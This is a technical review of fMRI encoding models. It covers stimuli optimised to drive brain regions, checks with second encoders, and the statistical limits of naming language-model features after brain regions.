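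In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) averaged linear encoders fitted to the eight participants of the Natural Scenes Dataset. For a face area, a body area and a word area, they picked the 40 photographs out of 72,000 with the highest predicted response and 40 with an average predicted response. They made matching sets of synthetic images with the generator and scanned six new people.

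Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, used a nonlinear encoder with three hidden layers. They optimised a compact description of the image, which a generator turned into a picture. Their scans targeted the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that responds to faces and emotion. They took 65 photographs with a predicted response near zero and altered each one to raise the prediction in one version and lower it in another. They showed these versions to six new people, along with the photographs that had the highest and lowest predictions.

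| Study | Mapping | Predicted response | Measured response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinkle and Lescroart | Linear | Each of five regions responds most to its own images | True in four of five regions; significant in three for one person and one for the other |
| Gu and colleagues | Linear | "Maximum" images above "average" ones in face, body and word areas | True in all three areas, for photographs and synthetic images |
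| Chen and colleagues | Nonlinear | "High" images above neutral photographs, "low" images below | "High" images above; "low" images not significantly below (p = 0.088) |
| Bladon and Bent | Nonlinear | 0.34 for the optimised face, 0.08 for a photograph | Nobody scanned |

Shinkle and Lescroart also optimised images on the average of four people's encoders and showed them to four others. V3, the body area and the face area each responded significantly more to images optimised for them than to images optimised for other regions. This is good evidence that the images have features specific to each region, and that this holds across people. But the comparison doesn't show that any of the images drove a region harder than a good photograph would.

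The other two studies did compare synthetic images with the best photographs. Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in the face and body areas. In the word area, the photographs produced stronger responses, probably because the text in the synthetic images was illegible. The amygdala study also found no significant difference between synthetic "high" images and the best photographs (p = 0.87). Each study had six participants, so a modest advantage could have gone undetected. For visual areas, a second encoder in the *NeuroVolve* study predicted stronger responses to synthetic images than to the best photographs in most participants and regions, but nobody has tested those images in a scanner.

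The synthetic images also had unintended effects. Both the "high" and the "low" amygdala images evoked more activity in V4 and neighbouring areas than the corresponding photographs did, perhaps because of their bright colours and textures. Gu and colleagues found a different effect outside the targeted region when they fitted an encoder to each of their six participants and made images for that person's face area. The targeted area responded no more strongly to a person's own synthetic images than to images made for the group, but three untargeted face regions further forward responded significantly more to a person's own synthetic images than to those made for other participants. Using personal encoders to choose photographs had hardly any benefit.

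Gu and colleagues found that the gap between the responses to "maximum" and "average" images was larger in participants and regions where the encoder was more accurate. They think control over brain responses is weaker than in monkeys partly because monkey researchers can record from single neurons while they adjust an image, whereas an fMRI study has to prepare its images in advance.

### Purer categories with each step

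Chen and colleagues used a separate network to sort each region's top 100 images into faces, bodies, scenes and text. They did this for photographs ranked by measured response, photographs ranked by predicted response, and synthetic images ranked by predicted response. The table gives the share of images in the expected category, averaged over the eight participants of the Natural Scenes Dataset.

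| Top 100 images | Face area | Body area | Place area | Word area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by measured response | 45.5% | 68.3% | 73.0% | 34.6% |
| Photographs, by predicted response | 60.0% | 69.9% | 90.9% | 50.0% |
| Synthetic images, by predicted response | 84.8% | 70.9% | 97.9% | 76.8% |

Except in the body area, the regions look more selective with each row further from the measurements. Some of the rise from the first row to the second is surely a real improvement, because each image was viewed only two or three times and noise lets weaker images into the measured top 100. Noise in the scans can't explain the rise from the second row to the third, since the same encoder ranked both sets. The optimiser may have reached purer examples of what the region prefers than everyday photographs contain, or the generator may draw tidier faces and signs, and we can't tell from the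 percentages which explanation is right.

The classifier also had to put every image into one of the four categories, and it could label a photograph of a person as either a face or a body. So the 45.5% does not mean that over half of the face area's strongest photographs lacked a face.

### Sentences and stories

To find stimuli for language regions, researchers have mostly searched existing text or had a language model write new text. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned five people as they read 1,000 varied six-word sentences. They averaged the responses over the left-hemisphere language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions that respond to language, and fitted a ridge regression to predict this average from one layer of GPT2-XL. The encoder's predictions for held-out sentences correlated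 with the measured responses at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

They then ran about 1.8 million sentences through the encoder and kept the 250 with the highest predictions ("drive") and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress"). A typical drive sentence was "Turin loves me not, nor will." and a typical suppress sentence was "We were sitting on the couch." In a side experiment, they instead used gradient steps to modify random sentences. The table shows how new participants' responses to these sentences differed from their responses to ordinary sentences.

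| Sentences | People | Drive | Suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search, shown in mixed order | 3 | +85.7% | −97.5% |
| Found by search, shown in blocks | 4 | +12.9% | −56.6% |
| Changed by gradient steps | 2 | +57% | No reduction |

The percentages depend heavily on how strong the response to ordinary sentences was, so the standardised effects from the first experiment are more reliable. The drive sentences raised the response by 0.27 standard deviations and the suppress sentences lowered it by 0.29. The encoder's predictions for single sentences ranged from about −0.6 to 0.6.

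Across all 1,500 sentences in the first experiment, predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.43. Tuckute and colleagues estimated that a perfect encoder would reach 0.62, given the noise and the differences between people. For the 1,000 ordinary sentences alone, the correlation was 0.30 and the estimated ceiling was 0.39. This result is the clearest success for a linear encoder on stimuli selected to be extreme, since both the sentences and the people were new to the encoder.

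The gradient method most likely failed at suppression because it often produced something like a list of words, and the encoder's training data contained no such input. The language network's response rises as sentences become less grammatical, peaks for sentences that are somewhat odd but still recognisably language, and then falls. The real sentences used to fit the linear mapping provide little information about where that peak lies.

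Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories in language neuroscience*, generated stimuli from verbal explanations of their encoders. They fitted linear encoders to three people who had each listened to 20 hours of stories, using features from the language model LLaMA. For each voxel, they ran every phrase of one to three words through the encoder and asked GPT-4 what the phrases with the highest predicted responses had in common, which gave explanations such as "food preparation" or "locations". GPT-4 then wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on one voxel's explanation, and the same three people read them in the scanner.

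Of 51 voxels, 41 responded more to the paragraph designed for them than to the others. The average rise was 0.198 standard deviations, roughly 30 to 50% of the estimated maximum of 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. These were favourable cases, because the researchers had hand-picked the 51 from the voxels with the most reliable predictions. In a later search of small patches of prefrontal cortex, also screened for reliability, paragraphs succeeded in 47 of 73 patches in one person and 21 of 128 in another.

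An explanation in words cannot carry adversarial texture, whereas changes to pixels can. It also allows finer tests. In one participant, paragraphs written for any one of three place-selective regions drove all three. Antonello and colleagues then looked for explanations that would raise one region and lower the other two. In the scanner, location names did this for the retrosplenial cortex and, surprisingly, unappetising foods did it for the parahippocampal place area. Spatial positions and directions, chosen for the occipital place area, still drove all three. An encoder that only reproduced textbook findings would probably not have suggested the food contrast.

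They also looked for text that would drive one part of the language network while suppressing the rest, and found none. They take this as strong support for the view that the network's parts work alike. But the search would also fail if the parts differed in some way that LLaMA's features don't capture.

### Checking with a second encoder

Optimisation favours stimuli whose responses the encoder overestimates. Researchers can check for this by predicting the responses with a second encoder that was not used in the optimisation. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen and colleagues optimised images on their nonlinear encoder, which used features from the BLIP network, and checked the finished images with a linear encoder on CLIP features. The second encoder's predictions also rose overall during optimisation, so the predicted increase was not merely due to a quirk of the first encoder.

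But the two encoders can be wrong in the same way. Suppose that a stimulus has a true response $t$, that both encoders make a shared error $c$, and that each adds a private error:

$$p = t + c + u_1, \qquad q = t + c + u_2$$

Suppose these quantities are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a variance of 1 for $t$ and 0.5 for each error. Among stimuli with a first prediction $p$ of 3, the second prediction $q$ averages 2.25 and the true response averages 1.5. The first encoder therefore overestimates the response by 1.5 on average, and the second corrects only half of that. If the encoders shared no error and each had a private error with variance 1, the second prediction would average 1.5, the same as the true response.

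The two *NeuroVolve* encoders could share errors because Chen and colleagues fitted both to the same people's responses to the same photographs, and both use feature networks trained on pictures paired with text. In the earlier example of a voxel that responds only to food, any encoder fitted to everyday photographs may give some weight to tableware. An optimiser could then fill an image with plates, and the second encoder would also predict a strong response. Using a linear mapping for the check doesn't remove this error, because it comes from the photographs.

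A second encoder is also a weaker check once it has been used to choose the stimuli. For the amygdala scans, Chen and colleagues used the second encoder to decide when to stop optimising and which of five versions of each image to keep. This is a sensible way to choose stimuli, but it makes the second encoder's predictions for the chosen images too high as well. Chen and colleagues warn that optimisation may exploit prediction errors on unfamiliar images.

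Agreement between similar encoders is still informative. Antonello and colleagues used the language model OPT to build a second linear encoder from the same fMRI data, then measured how closely its predictions for thousands of phrases matched those of the LLaMA encoder. Voxels with closer agreement responded more strongly to their paragraphs in all three participants. The size of the LLaMA encoder's predicted response to a paragraph was a poor guide to the measured response, with an average correlation of 0.19. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to drop a voxel before scanning, but agreement cannot rule out an error that both encoders learned from the same data.

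## When can an encoder stand in for a brain region in the study of an AI system?

An encoder can help researchers decide which features of an AI system to study more closely, as long as the inputs resemble what people saw or heard in the scanner. It provides much weaker evidence that a feature is face-like or social in the sense that a brain region is. Very few studies have used a nonlinear encoder this way, so most of the evidence comes from linear studies of language models.

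### From a region to a label

The procedure starts with the activations $h(s)$ that the AI system produces for each input $s$. A researcher fits an encoder $g$ that predicts a region's response from them, $\hat{y}(s) = g(h(s))$. The researcher then runs a much larger collection of inputs through the system and the encoder, and looks for features that go with a high predicted response. The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, which re-describes the activations as a few active patterns out of a list of thousands. If $z_j(s)$ is the activity of feature $j$ and $d_j$ its direction in the activations, there are two natural scores:

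$$a_j = \mathrm{corr}_s\big(z_j(s),\, \hat{y}(s)\big), \qquad \Delta_j = \mathrm{mean}_s\big[\,g(h(s) + \epsilon\, d_j) - g(h(s))\,\big]$$

The correlation $a_j$ shows whether the feature and the predicted response rise together, while the effect $\Delta_j$ shows how the prediction changes when the researcher adds a little of the feature. The two can differ. For example, if an encoder puts weight only on food, a tableware feature may correlate at 0.9 with its predictions even though adding tableware does not change them.

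Finally, the researcher names the top features after the region. Features that raise the prediction for the fusiform face area are called "face-like", and those that raise it for the temporoparietal junction, which responds when people think about other people's thoughts, are called "social".

Such a name can mean three things, each harder to establish than the one before:

- **Prediction.** The region responds more to inputs that activate the feature.
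- **Shared information.** The feature and the region distinguish the same things. A feature for the word "she" may predict a social region, because texts about people's thoughts are full of pronouns, but it would also respond to "she opened the tin".
- **Shared role.** The feature does for the AI system what the region does for the person. Removing a social feature should damage the system's reasoning about people, much as damage to the region would impair the person's.

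Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, gives an example of models predicting a brain region's activity without sharing the region's role. Language models trained only on text can predict activity in auditory cortex, although they have never processed a sound. Longer written words tend to have more speech sounds, which auditory cortex tracks. When Toneva's group removed information about word length from the model, it could no longer predict that activity. They recognised the problem only because neuroscientists already understand auditory cortex fairly well, and Toneva warns that such correlations could easily mislead researchers studying less familiar regions.

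Almost no published work seems to run the whole procedure with a nonlinear encoder, either in research papers or on the forums where AI safety researchers post. Researchers have used nonlinear encoders to simulate localiser scans and synthesise images, but their aim was to learn about the brain or the encoder itself.

### How much the proxy can get wrong

Even the prediction claim needs care, because the researcher measures how well the feature matches the encoder and how well the encoder matches the region, but not how well the feature matches the region. Two good matches don't add up to a third. Let $a$ be the correlation between the feature and the encoder's output, $r$ the correlation between that output and the region's true signal, and $\rho$ the unknown correlation between the feature and the region. Three quantities can have these correlations only if the determinant of their correlation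 matrix is not negative:

$$1 + 2ar\rho - a^2 - r^2 - \rho^2 \ge 0$$

Rearranging gives $(\rho - ar)^2 \le (1-a^2)(1-r^2)$, so

$$ar - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-r^2)} \;\le\; \rho \;\le\; ar + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-r^2)}$$

| Feature with encoder, $a$ | Encoder with region, $r$ | Feature with region, $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.13 to 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.12 to 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.28 to 1.00 |

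When $a$ and $r$ are both positive, the feature is certain to correlate positively with the region only if $a^2 + r^2$ exceeds 1. Here $r$ is the noise-normalised correlation, since it refers to the region's true signal.

The food and tableware encoder lies exactly on the boundary. On pictures where food and tableware vary independently, the tableware feature correlates at 0.55 with the encoder's output, and the output correlates at 0.84 with the region. The squares of these correlations add up to 1, and the tableware feature's correlation with the region could be anywhere from 0 to 0.92. The true value is 0, because the region responds only to food.

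A more accurate encoder narrows the range, but nonlinear mappings usually improve accuracy too little to narrow it much. For the participant whom Adeli and colleagues' encoders predicted best, switching from ridge regression to attention raises the lower limit for a feature with $a = 0.8$ only from 0.20 to 0.27.

The bound describes the worst case. The exact relation is

$$\rho = ar + c\,\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-r^2)}$$

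where $c$, between −1 and 1, is the correlation that remains between the feature and the region after the encoder's output has been accounted for. For a linear encoder fitted by least squares with unlimited data, $c$ is zero for every feature that is a weighted sum of the encoder's inputs. If the encoder's errors still correlated with such a feature, a different weight would have reduced them. The correlation is then simply $ar$, or 0.56 in the second row of the table. A ridge penalty breaks this rule, as the tableware shows. A nonlinear network follows it only if it has learned the best possible prediction from its inputs, and nobody can confirm that from a limited scan.

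The rule also holds only for inputs like those used in the fit. For inputs that people have already seen in the scanner, a researcher can correlate the feature directly with the measured responses and correct for noise. For new inputs, $r$ is unknown and usually lower. The winner of the film competition lost a third of its $r$ on new material. The same loss would lower an encoder's $r$ from 0.75 to 0.5, and a feature with $a = 0.8$ could then correlate negatively with the region.

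### Sparse features and language cortex

The closest published work uses the same components in the opposite direction, describing voxels with features that already have names. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used 7-tesla fMRI recordings of eight people who heard 200 sentences three times each. They ran the sentences through Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, and represented the activations of one layer with a sparse autoencoder of about 32,000 features. They also included each sentence's average surprisal, which measures how improbable its words were under the model.

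With so many candidate features, the best one for a voxel may match it by chance. If 32,000 features were unrelated to a voxel and to one another, the best of them would still correlate at about 0.3 with its responses to 200 sentences. Lepori and colleagues therefore selected features with a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, refitted the selected features with ridge regression, and tested the result on sentences left out of both steps. About 18 features per voxel predicted responses nearly as well as the model's full activations. Both predicted better than a control with mismatched features.

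The surprisal control changed the interpretation of some voxels. Earlier analysis of the same recordings had identified voxels that respond to hard-to-process sentences and others that respond to abstract or concrete meanings. Surprisal alone predicted responses in the first group as well as any set of features did, but the features improved predictions considerably in the abstract and concrete voxels. Features for emotions raised the predicted response in 144 of the 160 abstract voxels, and a feature for scenery lowered it in 156.

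Lepori and colleagues then examined voxels that respond reliably to language but fit neither pattern. Of 160 such voxels, 32 shared a set of ten features, including features for emotions, pronouns and people taking part in events. They searched another 1,490 such voxels across the left hemisphere for the same profile. In the five participants with more than three matching voxels, 143 of the 178 matching voxels (80%) lay within the usual location of the temporoparietal region for thinking about other minds. Of the voxels that the ten features predicted well but with different signs, 20 of 86 (23%) lay there.

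Because the search ignored anatomy, this is good evidence that voxels there respond to content about people, although three of the eight participants did not show the profile clearly. Lepori and colleagues don't claim that these voxels belong to that region, because the participants had not done a localiser scan for thinking about other minds.

The features were named from the texts that activate them most. Naming a feature after a brain region whose predicted response it raises is riskier, for the same reason that simulated contrasts can produce more false effects than true ones. If 2% of the features concern people, and 60% of those and 5% of the others raise the predicted response of a social region, about four in five "social" labels would be wrong.

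One of the two most widely selected features in the language regions could be mistaken for a feature for processing difficulty if someone named it from its effect on an encoder. It is active on a text's first token (a word or piece of a word). Lepori and colleagues averaged each feature over the sentence, so a first-token activation of 12 becomes 1 in a sentence of 12 tokens and 0.75 in one of 16. All their sentences had the same number of words, and rare words split into more tokens, so the average is lower for sentences with rarer words. The feature helps to predict many voxels, but inside the language model it marks the start of a text, as Lepori and colleagues recognised.

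They also say that they need only an interpretable set of predictors, so their work isn't subject to the common criticism that sparse autoencoder features may not affect what the language model does. That is fair for studying the brain, but the criticism applies in full when the subject is the AI system.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, with 16,000 to 32,000 features per layer. They had GPT-4 label each feature as semantic, syntactic, lexical, related to prediction, or other. Two graduate students checked 500 features per layer and changed 11% of the semantic labels. Guo and colleagues then predicted fMRI responses from eight people who had listened to about six hours of stories, and tested the encoders on whole stories left out of the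 fit.

Semantic features alone reached a correlation of 0.285, or 94% of the best score. There were about 6,700 of them, and almost any set of that size would predict something, so the researchers compared them with random sets of the same size and random sets of the same total variance. The semantic features did substantially better than the variance-matched sets. Matching the variance matters because ridge regression favours features that vary a lot.

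In their most convincing test, they used three earlier lines of research to predict in advance which of five regions would respond most to each of five kinds of meaning, such as emotion or place. The observed pattern correlated with the predicted one at 0.72. This supports the idea that language-model features can carry information that different regions also distinguish. But the evidence concerns groups of features, and they located the language regions with a standard atlas rather than in each participant.

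Neither result helps much with a network's rarer features. Lepori and colleagues found that encoders for the language regions drew mainly on the 128 most general features, about 0.4% of the total, and note that this may be because voxels are such a coarse measurement. A region may make much finer distinctions than its voxels reveal, so an encoder fitted to those voxels would be a poor guide to a network's more specialised features.

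### Decomposing the match with a language model

Another approach is to take everything in a language model that predicts the brain and ask how much of it has a name. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, compared a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B with 65 named properties of words in context, such as colour, harm, duration and speech. Four language models scored the properties, and their scores had reached 75 to 81% of the estimated ceiling set by agreement among 921 human raters. Seven people had listened to stories in the scanner. Kolling and Toneva trained the encoders on nine stories and tested them on a tenth, then divided the explained variance as in variance partitioning:

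| Share of response variance | Whole brain |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B alone | 0.039 |
| 65 named properties alone | 0.028 |
| Both together | 0.039 |
| Shared between them | 0.028 |
| Only LLaMA2-7B | 0.011 |
| Only the named properties | 0.0007 |

The named properties also explained 71% of the variance that LLaMA2-7B explained. All three parts were larger than those Kolling and Toneva obtained after shuffling the responses in blocks, which breaks the link with the words but keeps the signal's slow drift.

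No single property accounts for much of the shared variance. Removing the most important one lowered it by about 3%, and removing the top 20 lowered it by 27%, because the properties overlap. A label such as "social" would therefore describe a cluster of correlated properties. Speech rate could also inflate the shared variance, because the scores are summed over the words in each scan, so they partly depend on how fast the storyteller was speaking, and the comparison doesn't include this as a separate feature. Another possible source of inflation is that two of the four models that scored the properties belong to the same family as LLaMA2-7B, although their agreement with human raters makes this less worrying.

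The total variance explained is also small. Kolling and Toneva kept only voxels with a noise ceiling above 0.4. Even if that ceiling is a correlation and not its square, the LLaMA2-7B encoder explains at most about a quarter of the explainable variance in those voxels, so $r$ is about 0.49 or less. A feature would need to correlate with the encoder's output at 0.87 or more for the bound to guarantee even a positive correlation with the voxel.

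### Specialised models and their matching regions

Researchers can also change the AI system in a known way and see whether it aligns more closely with the expected brain region. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made versions of three language models that specialised in sensory, spatial, numerical, social or abstract content, or in reasoning. They specialised each model either by giving it an instruction or by training it further on suitable text. They fitted linear encoders to fMRI data from 62 people across three datasets, and defined the region for each domain using Neurosynth, a database that maps how reliably published studies mentioning a term report activity at each point in the brain.

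For every region, they ranked the six versions by how much better each predicted activity inside the region than outside it. Their main measure, which they call displacement, is

$$D = 3.5 - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{rank}_k$$

where $\mathrm{rank}_k$ is the rank of the matching version in region $k$, and 3.5 is the average rank expected by chance. If the matching versions ranked 1, 2, 2, 3, 1 and 3, the average would be 2 and the displacement 1.5.

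Displacement was positive in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and significant in 12. The largest displacement was 1.56, from instructed LLaMA models and three people who had listened to many hours of stories. The average over all 62 people ranged from 0.17 to 0.49. Whole-brain accuracy changed by only 0.1% with instructions and 1.0% with further training in the LLaMA models, so averaging over the whole brain would have hidden the effect.

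Sourati and colleagues used unusually thorough controls. They made some versions of the model by randomly changing its weights, and others that differed only in random seed and in the text sampled from a shared pool. They also trained versions on pirate English and similar styles, and instructed some to be experts in subjects such as zebra stripes. The versions trained on styles differed from one another nearly four times as much as the cognitive ones, but their differences did not fall in the predicted regions. A tougher control gave the model only the vocabulary of each domain, and the full instructions did better than this control in seven of nine comparisons.

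The results support a modest form of shared information, because the researchers knew what each version specialised in before they looked at the brain. But on average, the matching version predicted its region better than the other five by a correlation of only 0.0006 to 0.0014. The spatial version made by further training was clearly specialised in its behaviour, yet it matched the spatial region no better than chance. Someone who used that region to detect spatial processing in an AI system would have missed this specialisation.

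These studies are not fully independent either. Guo and colleagues, Kolling and Toneva, and Sourati and colleagues all used the same public recordings of people listening to stories, though Sourati and colleagues also used two other datasets. A peculiarity of those recordings could therefore affect the results of all three studies.

### Testing for a shared role

None of the studies above shows that a feature plays the same role as a region. Toneva suggests treating pretrained AI models as "model organisms", like mice or fruit flies, which researchers must first understand and then alter to test causes. Removing information about word length from a language model is one such experiment, and it can show that a suspected role was spurious. Confirming a role also requires evidence about the brain, from people with damage to the region or from experiments that stimulate it.

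Noema (December 2026) simulates the effect of perturbing one region's activity, so it is closer to that question than an encoder that only predicts responses to stimuli. But recordings of people watching pictures may not be enough on their own to simulate a perturbation correctly. Suppose regions A and B both respond to faces, and their activity correlates at 0.8. Silencing A will quiet B if A drives B, but may leave B unchanged if both receive their input from V4. The recordings could look the same in both cases.

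### Brunton and Mineault on prediction and explanation

Neuroscientists disagree about how much to expect from such models. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes teams investing tens of millions of dollars in foundation models of the brain, which are large networks trained on vast amounts of brain data. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building one in 2026. In a paired article in the *Journal of Neuroscience* on 11 November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body.

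According to the Society for Neuroscience's announcement of a live version of the debate (*Featured Panel Sessions*), Brunton argues that brains evolved to control bodies, so studying neural computation without a body limits what one can learn. Mineault replies that foundation models are building a shared stock of data in which prediction makes insight into mechanisms possible. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) also present humans as an attractive model for safe AI, partly because people perform robustly in unfamiliar conditions.

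When an encoder is used as a proxy, Brunton's objection applies most strongly to the claim of a shared role. Today's encoders are fitted to recordings of people who lay still while they watched or listened, so the recordings contain little about what a region does when a person acts. The objection matters much less to a researcher who only wants to know which pictures raise the response of the face area. Mineault's view has some support from story experiments by Antonello and colleagues, who used an encoder to form the hypothesis that unappetising food would drive a place region and then confirmed it in the scanner. This added a new fact about what the region responds to but did not yet identify a mechanism.

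Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents the company's encoder as a digital twin with which scientists can test theories without human subjects. *In silico neuroscience*, a conference tutorial by Bersch and Gifford (2026), instead recommends using simulated responses for exploration before targeted tests on people. The evidence so far favours this more cautious approach, because encoders do worst on unusual inputs, and new theories are often about such inputs.

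### Controls before naming a feature

A researcher who wants to name a feature after a region can rule out many mistakes without new scans:

| Control | What the researcher does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear baseline | Ranks the features again with a ridge encoder on the same activations | Labels that exist only because the nonlinear mapping did the computation itself |
| Untrained network | Repeats the procedure on a copy with random weights | Labels that come from input length, position or the network's design |
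| Encoders for other regions | Ranks the same features for several regions | Features that raise responses almost everywhere |
| Shuffled responses | Refits the encoder on responses shuffled in blocks, then repeats the whole search | Features that came out on top by chance |
| Second encoder | Uses another network's activations and, if possible, other people's scans | Errors peculiar to one network or one set of recordings |
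| New scans | Measures the region's response to inputs chosen for the feature | Errors that all the encoders share, including those on new kinds of input |

When a label disagrees with the linear baseline, the label depends on the mapping, so a researcher should test it before relying on it. The label may still be correct, because the region may combine features nonlinearly.

In the language network, features that Lepori and colleagues selected for one voxel predicted voxels in the same region with an average score of 0.51 and voxels in other language regions with 0.50. A feature that predicts Broca's area would predict the rest of the network nearly as well, so naming it after Broca's area would be arbitrary.

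A shuffled control has to repeat every choice the researcher made. Sourati and colleagues tried many settings, such as the layer, and kept the best. When they put wrongly matched models through the same search, displacement averaged 0.31, although chance for a single fixed setting is 0. The correctly matched models reached 0.55, which was still significantly higher, but comparing it with 0 would have overstated the effect.

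A second encoder is most informative on inputs where its predictions differ from the first's. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes "controversial" stimuli, which researchers synthesise so that competing models make different predictions. People and models all classify ordinary handwritten digits almost perfectly, so those digits can't distinguish the models. If one model classifies an ambiguous digit as a 3 and another as a 7, people's answers show which model is closer to human judgment. Researchers could apply the same approach to a proposed social feature by finding sentences about people for which a linear and a nonlinear encoder predict opposite responses, then scanning people as they read them.

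Such a scan need not be large. Suppose inputs with the feature raise a region's average response to a single presentation by a quarter of a standard deviation over matched inputs without it. If the responses were independent, about 250 presentations of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Matching the two sets is harder. They should be alike in length, word frequency and anything else that usually accompanies the feature, because otherwise the scan will only confirm that the feature predicts the region's response.
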